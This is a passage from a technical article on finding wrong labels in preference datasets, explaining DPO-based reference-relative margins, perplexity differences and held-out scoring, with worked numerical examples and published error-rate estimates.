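# Detecting label errors in preference data by comparing a model's confidence with a reference model's

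## Preference labels, reward models and how labels go wrong

Developers train language models partly on comparisons. A person, or sometimes another model, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. That choice becomes a label in a preference dataset. Some of these labels are wrong, and a model trained on them can learn to favour worse responses. Checking a hundred thousand labels by hand costs too much, so researchers look for automatic ways to find the bad ones. One family of methods measures how much more a trained model favours the chosen response than a fixed reference model does. This score is called the reference-relative margin, and researchers treat a low margin as a sign of a bad label. The main open question is whether the score reflects which labels are correct or only the labellers' consistent habits, including their biases.

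### From a preference pair to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has about 161,000 training pairs. In one of them, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking with the dog to learn what it needs, while the rejected response suggests a large bed, a pillow and toys. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored the dataset with eight reward models trained largely on other data, and all eight preferred the rejected response in this pair. The pair has a flipped label, meaning that the worse response is labelled chosen.

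A reward model gives each response a number, higher for responses people prefer. The standard link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1.5 gives 0.82. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. Training then minimises the log-loss over all pairs:

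loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. The model assigns the recorded label a probability of p = σ(reward gap). The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − p), so each update raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to 1 − p.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the list of dog presents 2.0 and the advice to talk with the dog 0.5.

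| Label on the pair | Reward gap | p | Loss | Weight 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (presents chosen) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Flipped (talking chosen) | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The correct label matches the model's prediction, so training on the pair changes the model very little. The flipped label pushes the rewards in the wrong direction, about 4.5 times as hard. At the start of training, when all gaps are near zero, both labels would have had the same weight of 0.5, so flipped labels gain influence as the model improves. A label that contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs also has a high loss, which makes it possible to detect.

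Reinforcement learning is then usually used to train a language model (the policy) to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It replaces the reward r(x, y) with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to response y, and β is a constant. The loss and the weight 1 − p keep the same form, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sets out. Many experiments on label errors train a DPO policy but no reward model, and results for one may not hold for the other.

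### Four kinds of label problem

Yeh and colleagues also asked three people to relabel 160 HH-RLHF pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Among the pairs where none of the eight reward models agreed with the label and the new annotators also voted against it, only 64% were plain mistakes. The rest involved differences in taste or standards, or two responses that were both harmful or useless. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat every suspicious label as flipped.

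Some labels are flipped for reasons unrelated to the responses' content, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button or stops paying attention. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, call such errors "completely at random". In a likely example from HH-RLHF, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other suggestions. The chosen response offers to design a custom board game, while the rejected one proposes dancing, a hike or cooking together. One pair isn't enough to prove that its error was random, because randomness depends on how errors are distributed across the whole dataset. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, a response that would be preferred with probability p without flips is labeled as preferred with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, that is 0.74. Random flips weaken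 the preference signal but don't reverse it as long as ε is below one half.

Other errors grow more likely as the two responses come closer in quality. In one pair that Yeh and colleagues count as a mistake, about organising a funeral for a friend's relative, the chosen response says to contact a funeral service provider, while the rejected one advises first finding out what the friend has already arranged and offering to help. The rejected response is more considerate, but a hurried reader could easily miss that. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulate this kind of error by letting the better response win with probability σ(quality gap / γ), where a larger γ means noisier labels. At the γ they use for a 20% error rate in dialogue data, the worse response wins 28% of the time when the quality gap is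 0.5 and about 2% of the time when it is 2.

It is less certain how closely real labels follow this curve. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowd labels on the same pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with two annotators of each type per pair. The two groups' majority labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from closely matched models and on 51.4% of pairs from models far apart in quality. If difficulty drove the differences, the second figure should be clearly lower. This is a rough test, though, because it uses the models' average quality, and a strong model can still write a weak response.

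Systematic label bias follows a rule, such as preferring the longer answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. One says in ten words that exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress. The other takes 41 words to make much the same points, with phrases such as "muscular fortification". A labeller who mistakes length for thoroughness will choose the longer answer here and in every similar pair. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, preference labels record which response won but not why. A reward model trained on them can therefore learn the labeller's bias along with their judgement. The model then agrees with the biased labels, so their loss is low.

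Chosen responses skew toward some features more than others. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork collection, which underlies many open reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A list is sometimes the better answer, so this figure is not an error rate. For length, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among chosen ones, while *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a modest effect in the data it examines.

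Finally, some pairs have no right label. In one example, a user who has already heard some suggestions for San Diego asks for more. One response recommends Legoland and the zoo, and the other recommends shopping and craft beer. Yeh and colleagues class the pair as subjective because the better answer depends on who is asking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building a large preference dataset, reports many pairs that even trained annotators could not label with confidence.

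Sometimes the annotator has no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Averaging may not remove the effect of such instability. In their data on harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half. A label is correct if it agrees with the judgement that the dataset's makers meant to record. If they never specified whose judgement they meant, or if the person they meant had none, "correct" has no clear meaning.

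### How many labels are wrong

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in public datasets range from under 2% to nearly 50%. The widest recent set comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ran the open-source tool Cleanlab on five datasets. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge a random sample of HH-RLHF labels. The last three rows of the table are from 2024 and are included for historical context.

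| Source | Dataset | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues (2026) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% | Cleanlab flags, unchecked |
| | HelpSteer | 3.58% | Same |
| | UltraFeedback | 6.09% | Same |
| | HH-RLHF | 38.97% | Same |
| | SHP | 47.77% | Same |
| Song and colleagues (2026) | HH-RLHF, training pairs | 14.9% | Labels faulted by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| | HH-RLHF, test pairs | 18.4% | Same |
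| Jha (2026) | MultiPref | 9.2% | Experts and crowd, each unanimous, name opposite winners |
| Yeh and colleagues (2024) | HH-RLHF | 7.11% | None of eight reward models backs the label |
| | HH-RLHF | 18.66% | One to three of the eight back it |
| Gao and colleagues (2024) | MT-Bench | 19–37% | Human labels, mostly disagreement with other labels |

Estimates of the label error rate in HH-RLHF range from 7% to 39%, so the method matters at least as much as the data. The highest estimate, 38.97%, comes from Pan and colleagues, who used Cleanlab. Cleanlab trains several models on parts of a dataset and checks how much confidence each label gets from the models that were not trained on it. Nobody verified the labels it flagged. Pan and colleagues also count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that Cleanlab judged each response on its own. A decent response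 can lose to a better one, and this can't be detected from one response alone. Much of the 38.97% probably reflects this mismatch, so it should not be read as the share of flipped pairs.

The 14.9% from Song and colleagues is closer to an error rate, because the judge looked at both responses. But the judge saw each pair next to the similar pair that most contradicted it, which encourages fault-finding. The team also repeated its audit of the test pairs with models from two other companies. All three models agreed on only 48% of the pairs, mainly because some called labels wrong more readily than others.

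The rate at which people disagree can be higher or lower than their error rate. Two annotators who each make independent mistakes on 10% of pairs will disagree on 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), nearly double the true error rate. If both prefer long answers, they will agree on the pairs where that habit misleads them, and those errors will not show up as disagreement. When experts and crowd workers apply different standards, they may disagree without either being mistaken. The 9.2% in MultiPref covers only pairs on which each group was unanimous, which leaves out most of the hard cases, since the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs.

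### Measuring a detector

A detector ranks labels from most to least suspicious. Suppose it ranks ten labels, three of them bad, and the bad ones rank first, third and sixth.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn bad label ranks as more suspicious than a randomly drawn good one, and chance gives 0.5. Here there are 21 pairs of one bad and one good label. The three bad labels rank above seven, six and four good ones, so the bad label ranks higher in 17 pairs and the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

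Precision is the share of flagged labels that are bad, and recall is the share of bad labels that the detector flags. Both depend on how many labels the user chooses to flag. Flagging only the top label gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%. Flagging the top four gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 67%.

Unlike AUROC, precision also depends on how common bad labels are. A detector that catches 80% of bad labels and wrongly flags 10% of good ones has a precision of 67% if a fifth of the labels are bad, but only 25% if 4% are bad. Precision can be about that low in practice. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded responses, Song and colleagues used a different kind of detector to pick 70 suspicious pairs of similar responses with opposite ratings. Their language-model judge confirmed 18 as contradictions, a precision of 25.7%, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control group.

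Recall is harder to measure on real data because it requires knowing every bad label in the set. A common workaround is to flip a known share of labels at random and count how many of them the detector finds. The result applies only to random flips. The test also treats every unflipped label as correct, so an existing mistake that the detector finds counts as a false alarm.

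## How a labelled pair is scored against a reference model

To rank labels by suspicion, a detector needs a number for each pair. The reference-relative margin is one such number, and it takes four log-probabilities to compute. The scoring model π and the reference model π_ref each read the prompt and assign a log-probability to the chosen response and to the rejected one. The margin is then

m = β × [(log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)) − (log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected))].

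Each round bracket is the scoring model's gain over the reference on one response. A positive margin means the scoring model gained more on the chosen response, which supports the label, while a negative margin counts against the label. The formula comes from the mathematics of DPO and was not designed to find label errors.

### Where the formula comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the reinforcement learning goal of a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference:

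maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the responses that π writes, and β sets the price of drifting. Putting both parts under one average gives r − β log(π / π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)) ].

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one over all possible responses. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), makes it one. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and this rescaled denominator, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence matters, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

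π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy is the reference model reweighted towards responses with high rewards. At β = 0.1, the paper's default, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times what it is under the reference model.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

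The last term, β log Z(x), is impractical to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, so the term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The difference is the margin m, and the probability of the recorded label is σ(m). DPO trains the policy by minimising −log σ(m).

The term β log(π / π_ref) for a single response, which researchers call its implicit reward, leaves out an unknown amount that differs between prompts. This amount cancels within a pair because both responses share a prompt, but it doesn't cancel across prompts, so comparing implicit rewards across prompts can mislead.

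Conversely, any language model is the best policy for its own implicit reward, provided that the reference gives every response some probability. Anyone can therefore compute a margin from two off-the-shelf models without running DPO, and *Dr. SoW* (2024) describes labelling preference data this way. The result is always a mathematically valid reward, but whether it relates to human preferences depends on the choice of models.

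### The margin as an estimate of labelling frequency

Suppose that a share α of labellers would choose response A over response B. Over many labels for this pair, the average DPO loss is

−α log σ(m) − (1 − α) log σ(−m),

where m is the margin with A as the chosen response. The slope of this loss with respect to m is σ(m) − α. Training lowers the margin when σ(m) is above α and raises it when σ(m) is below α, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = α, or m = log(α / (1 − α)). An even split gives a margin of 0, a 60% majority gives 0.41 and a 90% majority gives 2.20.

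Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the same result for the policy's probabilities. At the optimum,

π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the margin again. The argument depends only on the form of the loss, so it also applies to the reward gap of a separate reward model.

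The share α describes what labellers choose, which may not be correct. If labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, the margin for a label favouring the longer answer approaches 1.39, and the label looks sound.

Almost no dataset reveals α directly. Chen and colleagues note that most use a single rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice. With one label, the observed share is 1, and the loss on that pair, taken alone, keeps falling as the margin grows. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, points out that such one-sided labels could in theory push the learned differences towards infinity. This usually doesn't happen, because training stops after a limited number of steps and because the model uses the same weights for every pair, so contrary labels on similar pairs limit the margin.

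In practice, the margin is closer to an estimate of how often labellers made the same choice on similar pairs. This estimate can fail when a model trains on a flipped label for long enough to memorise it, because the margin then turns positive.

One way to test the link between margins and label frequencies is to swap labels at random and measure how much the margins shrink. If margins followed frequencies exactly, a pair with a 90% majority would lose half its margin once 19% of labels were swapped. Pairs with smaller majorities would need more swaps, but never more than 25%. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) ran such a test with explicit reward models on HH-RLHF, swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The mean reward gap fell steadily as swaps increased. For DeBERTa, an encoder model, the gap halved at 16.3%, which fits the prediction. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, it halved only at 32.6%,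 so Gemma's gaps followed the frequencies loosely at best.

Accuracy was much less sensitive to swapped labels than the size of the gap. DeBERTa still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of labels swapped, as expected if random flips weaken a majority without reversing it. The size of the gap therefore gives information about label noise that accuracy does not. However, the rewards were not random even with 50% of labels swapped, when the labels contain no information about preferences. Their correlation with response length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels.

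The scale of the margin also depends on the model and how far it has been trained. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the margin to decide during DPO training whether to follow a label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. They first subtract a running mean from the margin and divide by a running standard deviation, so a margin counts as low only relative to other recent margins. They still warn against treating the result as a ground-truth audit of the dataset.

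### A worked example

In this example pair, the chosen response has 80 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and the rejected one has 60. The log-probabilities in the first two rows are given, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, scoring model | −120 | −95 | −25 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −126 | −97 | −29 |
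| Gain over the reference | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Gain per token | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Log-perplexity, scoring model | 1.500 | 1.583 | −0.083 |
| Log-perplexity, reference model | 1.575 | 1.617 | −0.042 |

The raw likelihood gap is −25, which means the scoring model gives the rejected response about 72 billion times the probability of the chosen one. A detector based on the raw gap would flag the label with high confidence.

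Under the reference model, however, the rejected response is about 4 trillion times as probable as the chosen one. The scoring model has moved the odds towards the chosen response by a factor of e^4, or about 55, so the reference-relative difference is +4. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, which is weak support for the label. If the scoring model had reached the optimum of its DPO training, one would expect about six in ten labellers to agree with the label.

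Changing β changes the probability but not the sign of the margin. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same four numbers give a margin of 2.0 and a probability of 0.88. σ(m) can be read as a frequency only with the β used in training. For two off-the-shelf models there may be no such β, and then only the order and signs of the scores are meaningful. β is also easy to count twice. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) includes it in the implicit reward and then multiplies by it again in the loss formula. In the example with β = 0.1, that would reduce the margin from 0.4 to 0.04 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.51.

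### What the subtraction removes

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is positive, so long responses get low log-probabilities whatever their quality. In the example, each token lowers the total by about 1.5 under the scoring model, so the chosen response's 20 extra tokens lower it by roughly 30, more than the entire raw gap. Those tokens lower the reference model's log-probability by nearly the same amount, so subtracting it removes most of the length effect.

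Fluency and familiar phrasing also affect a response's probability. Both models assign higher probability to a stock opening than to an unusual one, and lower probability to text with a spelling mistake. These effects are weak evidence of which response a labeller would prefer, and they cancel to the extent that the two models agree on them.

Without subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, other influences on a response's probability can easily hide the effect of preference training. Chen and colleagues tested four preference-tuned models, two of them trained with DPO, on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The models gave the preferred response the higher raw probability in only 40–42% of pairs, so a detector based on the sign of the raw log-probability gap would have marked about 60% of the labels as wrong. When each log-probability was divided by the response's length, the preferred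 response scored higher in 53–54% of pairs, barely above chance.

The same team trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked in the wrong order, even though margins had risen on most pairs. The policy was learning from the labels, but its raw probabilities still largely reflected those of the reference model.

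In the worked example, the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is 29 lower than for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the raw gap therefore turns positive only when the margin exceeds 2.9, which under the theory corresponds to a label probability of about 0.95. A correct label that 80% or even 90% of labellers would endorse would still fail the raw test, even after perfect training.

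### What the subtraction leaves

Subtraction cancels only what the two models have in common. If the scoring model learns from the preference labels to favour long answers and the reference model does not, that bias stays in the margin. A fault that both models share cancels, so the margin does not reveal it. Cho and colleagues list shared systematic errors among the limitations of their method.

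Length also affects the margin in a subtler way, because the margin adds up a log-ratio for every token and a small gain per token grows with the number of tokens. If every token in both responses gained 0.05, the 80-token response would gain 4 and the 60-token response only 3. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when it is shorter. They attribute this to the formula itself, apart from any preference for length in the labels. An explicit reward model gives each response a single number instead of summing over tokens, though it can still learn a length bias from its data.

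Lu and colleagues consider two ways to correct for length. The first averages the gain per token and multiplies it by the mean length of the two responses. In the worked example, where the mean is 70 tokens, this reduces the difference from 4 to 2.9 and the margin from 0.40 to 0.29. The second randomly samples tokens from the longer response, 60 in this example, so that both sums have the same number of terms. They prefer this method because it keeps the variation between tokens. On average, it gives a difference of 2.5 and a margin of 0.25. Both results still support the label, but more than a quarter of the original margin came from length.

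The margin is also sensitive to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit reward models and DPO-style implicit ones from the same language models on the same data. In a controlled test, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both types of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models still made no mistakes, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

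An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Training that makes one phrase more probable can make another phrase with the same meaning less probable, because the two are alternatives at the same point in the sentence. A correct label can therefore receive a negative margin merely because the better response uses unfamiliar words.

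The effect is smaller on ordinary data but still substantial. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit models ranked 64.6% of held-out pairs correctly and the explicit ones 75.2%. The sign of the implicit models' margin therefore contradicted the label on about 35% of held-out pairs, whereas Cleanlab flagged only 6% of UltraFeedback in the estimate by Pan and colleagues. Neither figure is a verified error rate, but the difference suggests that most of the negative margins belonged to correct labels. Implicit models did better on mathematics and code, which were outside the training set's focus on general chat, ranking 72.0% of pairs correctly against 62.1% for explicit models. Razin and colleagues also trained implicit models without a reference, and the gap between the two types persisted, so subtracting the reference term does not seem to cause it.

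### The perplexity difference

Another way to handle length is to average over tokens and use no reference at all. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a text that the model finds likely has a low perplexity. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, define

PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt + chosen) − log PPL(prompt + rejected).

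Its sign runs the other way from the margin's. A high PPLDiff means that the chosen response is the less likely one per token, which makes the label suspicious. (The paper reverses the rule in its introduction and again in its description of the method, but its abstract and its explanation of the formula agree on this direction.)

Without the prompt tokens, PPLDiff for the worked example is 120/80 − 95/60 = 1.500 − 1.583 = −0.083. This is negative, so it supports the label, as the margin does. But the reference model's PPLDiff on this pair was already −0.042, so about half of the apparent support was there before the scoring model was trained on preferences.

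The published formula includes the prompt, which can change the sign of PPLDiff. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100, so that it is more predictable per token than either response. PPLDiff becomes 220/180 − 195/160, or about +0.003, and the label now looks very slightly suspicious. Although the prompt is the same for both responses, it does not cancel as Z(x) does in the margin, because it makes up a larger part of the shorter text and lowers that text's average more.

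PPLDiff does not subtract a reference model's score, so it depends on preference training to be informative. Kong and colleagues measured it with Llama2-7B on a version of HH-RLHF in which they had flipped 20% of the labels. Before preference training, the values for good and flipped labels formed a single hump around zero. After DPO training on a small trusted set, they formed two overlapping humps, which the PerpCorrect procedure uses to find and flip bad labels. The first result supports using a reference model, because the model's preferences before training gave almost no information about which labels were flipped, and subtracting them should therefore remove little useful signal.

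### Two earlier scores with a different baseline

The idea of judging a label against a baseline model is older than DPO. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, wanted to measure how hard a single example is for a given type of model. They fine-tune one copy of the model normally and another on the same labels with the input left blank. The pointwise V-information of an example is

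PVI = log₂ p(label | input) − log₂ p(label | blank input).

The blank-input model can learn only how common each label is. PVI therefore measures, in bits, how much the input helped to predict the label. A negative value means the model would have done better by ignoring the input, which can happen when the label is wrong. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabelled. Others may only be difficult. People could reasonably disagree about "Cynthia chewed", for example, which is marked as ungrammatical and scores −3.5 bits.

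For preference pairs, this baseline adds little. If the two responses appear in random order, a model given neither can only assign each label a probability of 0.5. PVI is then 1 + log₂ p, where p is the trained model's probability for the label, so it ranks labels in the same order as the ordinary loss. For example, a label with p = 0.60 scores 0.26 bits and one with p = 0.18 scores −1.47 bits. The DPO reference, by contrast, is given the responses but has usually not been trained on the preference labels, so it can correct for how probable each text was before preference training.

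Qi and colleagues use the reference-relative margin as a measure of difficulty. They train on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, counting negative values as the smallest. Across four datasets, and for both reward models and DPO policies, this beat training on all the data in more than two thirds of cases. The result makes it unlikely that most low-margin pairs have flipped labels, because training on mostly flipped labels should have hurt performance.

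The reducible holdout loss, or RHO-LOSS, had yet another purpose. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to speed up training by choosing the most useful examples at each step. Picking those with the highest loss fails on noisy data, because many of them have wrong labels. So they train a second, often smaller, model on held-out data and subtract its loss:

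RHO-LOSS = loss of the model in training − loss of the held-out model.

A high score means that the current model gets the label wrong but a model trained on other data can predict it, so the current model can still learn from the example. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with noisy labels, training on high-scoring examples reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than training on randomly selected ones.

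A low score, meaning a small difference between the model's loss and the held-out loss, can come from a correct label that the model has already learned or from a flipped label. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a correct label that the model has not yet learned has a loss of 0.69 and a held-out loss of 0.20, which gives a score of 0.49. Once the model has learned it, the loss falls to 0.20 and the score to 0. A flipped label with a loss of 1.70 and a held-out loss of 1.60 scores 0.10. Mindermann and colleagues want to skip both the learned label and the flipped one, so similar scores suit them, but a detector has to distinguish the two. It can do so with the held-out loss alone, which is 1.60 for the flipped label and 0.20 for the correct one. The held-out loss can also be high for unusual inputs, but the held-out model cannot have memorised the mistake because it never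 trained on that label.

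## Choosing the scoring model and the reference model

The margin can be computed with any two language models, but what a low margin means depends on which models are used. The margin can reflect only the preference information that the scoring model learned from. The reference model determines how much of that learning affects the margin, because anything the two models share cancels out.

### Four sources for the scoring model

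The scoring model that takes the least extra compute is often one that already exists. A developer who has trained a DPO policy on the full dataset can score the same labels with it just by running it over the data. Its training covered every pattern in the dataset, including the rare ones, but also every wrong label, which it may have memorised.

Another option is to train on a random subset and score the rest. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) did this with only 2,000 pairs. Training then takes little compute and leaves most pairs unseen, but the subset has about the same error rate as the whole dataset, and a small one contains few examples of unusual requests. Deng and colleagues found that margins from scoring models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely with each other but only weakly with the reward gaps of a public reward model. Two scoring models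 trained on the same data may have learned the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

Most of the work in building a trusted set is having people check every label. PerpCorrect, the perplexity-based procedure, needs only about 50 checked pairs to train its first scoring model. A model trained on a trusted set learns from correct labels, but only for the kinds of request in the set. For example, a model trained on 50 pairs about cooking and travel would learn little about medical questions.

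An off-the-shelf model needs no training. Qi and colleagues use a public DPO model as the scoring model and its checkpoint from before preference training as the reference. They use the scores to select data for a different model, so the same scores can be reused in later projects. The public model has not memorised the suspect labels unless its developers trained it on the same dataset, which is worth checking. But it has learned other labellers' preferences, so if those labellers liked long answers and the new dataset favours short ones, many correct labels will get negative margins.

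### Why a model memorises the labels it trains on

Pan and colleagues give a short derivation of why ordinary training fits wrong labels. If the label for an input is wrong with probability ρ, the expected loss is

(1 − ρ) × loss against the correct label + ρ × loss against a wrong label.

Minimising the total also means reducing the second term, which leads the model to fit the label errors. This has been proved for reward models trained on individually rated responses, but the same reasoning applies to pairs. Most preference pairs have only one label, and if it is wrong, the loss on that pair falls only as the model learns the wrong preference. A large model has enough parameters to do this for each mislabelled pair separately.

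The weight 1 − p in the loss makes the problem worse as training goes on. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped, and the model has learned the general pattern well enough to give correct labels a probability of 0.95 and flipped ones 0.05. In every 100 pairs, the 80 correct labels have a combined weight of 80 × 0.05 = 4, and the 20 flipped ones have 20 × 0.95 = 19. The flipped labels now have more than 80% of the total weight, so with further training the model mostly memorises errors.

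Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation in explicit reward models. For each of two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, they trained 25 models with 1 billion parameters, each on a different subset. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models gave its label, minus the average from the other five.

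Models that had trained on a pair and models that had not both gave most labels a high probability, and large differences were rare. In PRISM, the pairs with large differences typically had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. The models had learned that people usually prefer longer responses, so they got these pairs wrong when they had not seen them and memorised them when they had. A detector that scores its own training data would miss such disagreements, whether or not the label was wrong. Many of these labels were probably right, since the person who wrote the prompt also rated the responses.

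Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the training data) to study memorisation, but validation accuracy was best after one. Stopping after one epoch should also reduce memorisation. A model with 3 billion parameters memorised slightly more. The researchers leave DPO models to future work, so the size of the effect in those models is less certain.

### Scoring pairs the model has not seen

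The remedy is to score each label with a model that did not train on it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, do this in a method called Selective DPO. They start from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers before any preference training. The steps are:

1. Split the preference dataset at random into two halves.
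2. Train one DPO policy on each half, with the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference.
3. Score each half with the policy trained on the other half.
4. Repeat with two more random splits, which gives six policies and three scores for every pair.
5. Average the three scores.

One study scores each pair by its DPO loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin. For a single policy, ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest margin. Across ten training subsets and four models, policies learned 300 unseen test pairs in a similar order, so the ranking is not mostly chance.

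Training six policies, each on half the data, takes as much compute as three full training runs. Gao and colleagues found that using more scoring models led to a better final policy, and they settled on six as a compromise. Splitting the data in half once and training a policy on each half takes the compute of only one full run, but gives a single, noisier score per pair. Splitting the data into five parts and training each of five models on four of them takes the compute of four full runs, and each model learns from 80% of the data instead of 50%. The memorisation experiment trained 25 models for three epochs each, equivalent to 60 passes through each dataset, which is too much compute for routine use.

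A smaller scoring model also saves money. When Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank data for a 7-billion-parameter policy, the policy was slightly worse than when the larger model ranked the data itself. However, they didn't measure how many wrong labels each ranking found.

Verhoeven and colleagues kept all of a user's pairs in the same half of the split, because a model trained on some of a user's choices can partly predict the others. Pairs that share a prompt should stay together for the same reason. Margins from different policies can differ in scale, so it is safer to standardise them before merging the halves into one ranking.

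Held-out scoring prevents a model from recalling individual labels, but both halves still teach any habit that runs through the whole dataset.

### Choosing the reference model

The usual reference for a DPO policy is the model its training started from. The theory supports this choice, because a margin computed with a reference other than the one used in training does not estimate how often labellers would choose a response. *Dr. SoW* tests whether this choice is also the best in practice. It scores a response by the log-density ratio, log(π_strong / π_weak), where the strong model is better aligned with human preferences than the weak one. This ratio is the implicit reward without the factor β.

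The experiments cover 221 pairs of public models, 121 from the Mistral-7B family and 100 from the Llama-8B family. They use ArenaHard to measure alignment, comparing a model's answers to difficult questions with a fixed competitor's answers. They measure how well the ratio works as a reward by its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,850 prompts, each with a better and a worse response that people have verified.

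Accuracy was higher when the two models differed more in alignment, and fell to around 50%, or chance, when they were about equally aligned. This would happen if subtracting one model's confidence from the other's removed most of the information about preferences that they share and left differences unrelated to preferences.

The reference used in DPO training was often not the best one. One experiment used models from several rounds of DPO, each starting from the result of the round before. In theory, the previous round's model is the right reference for each new one. In practice, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, consistently gave higher accuracy. The logarithms suggest why:

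log(round 2 / base) = log(round 2 / round 1) + log(round 1 / SFT) + log(SFT / base).

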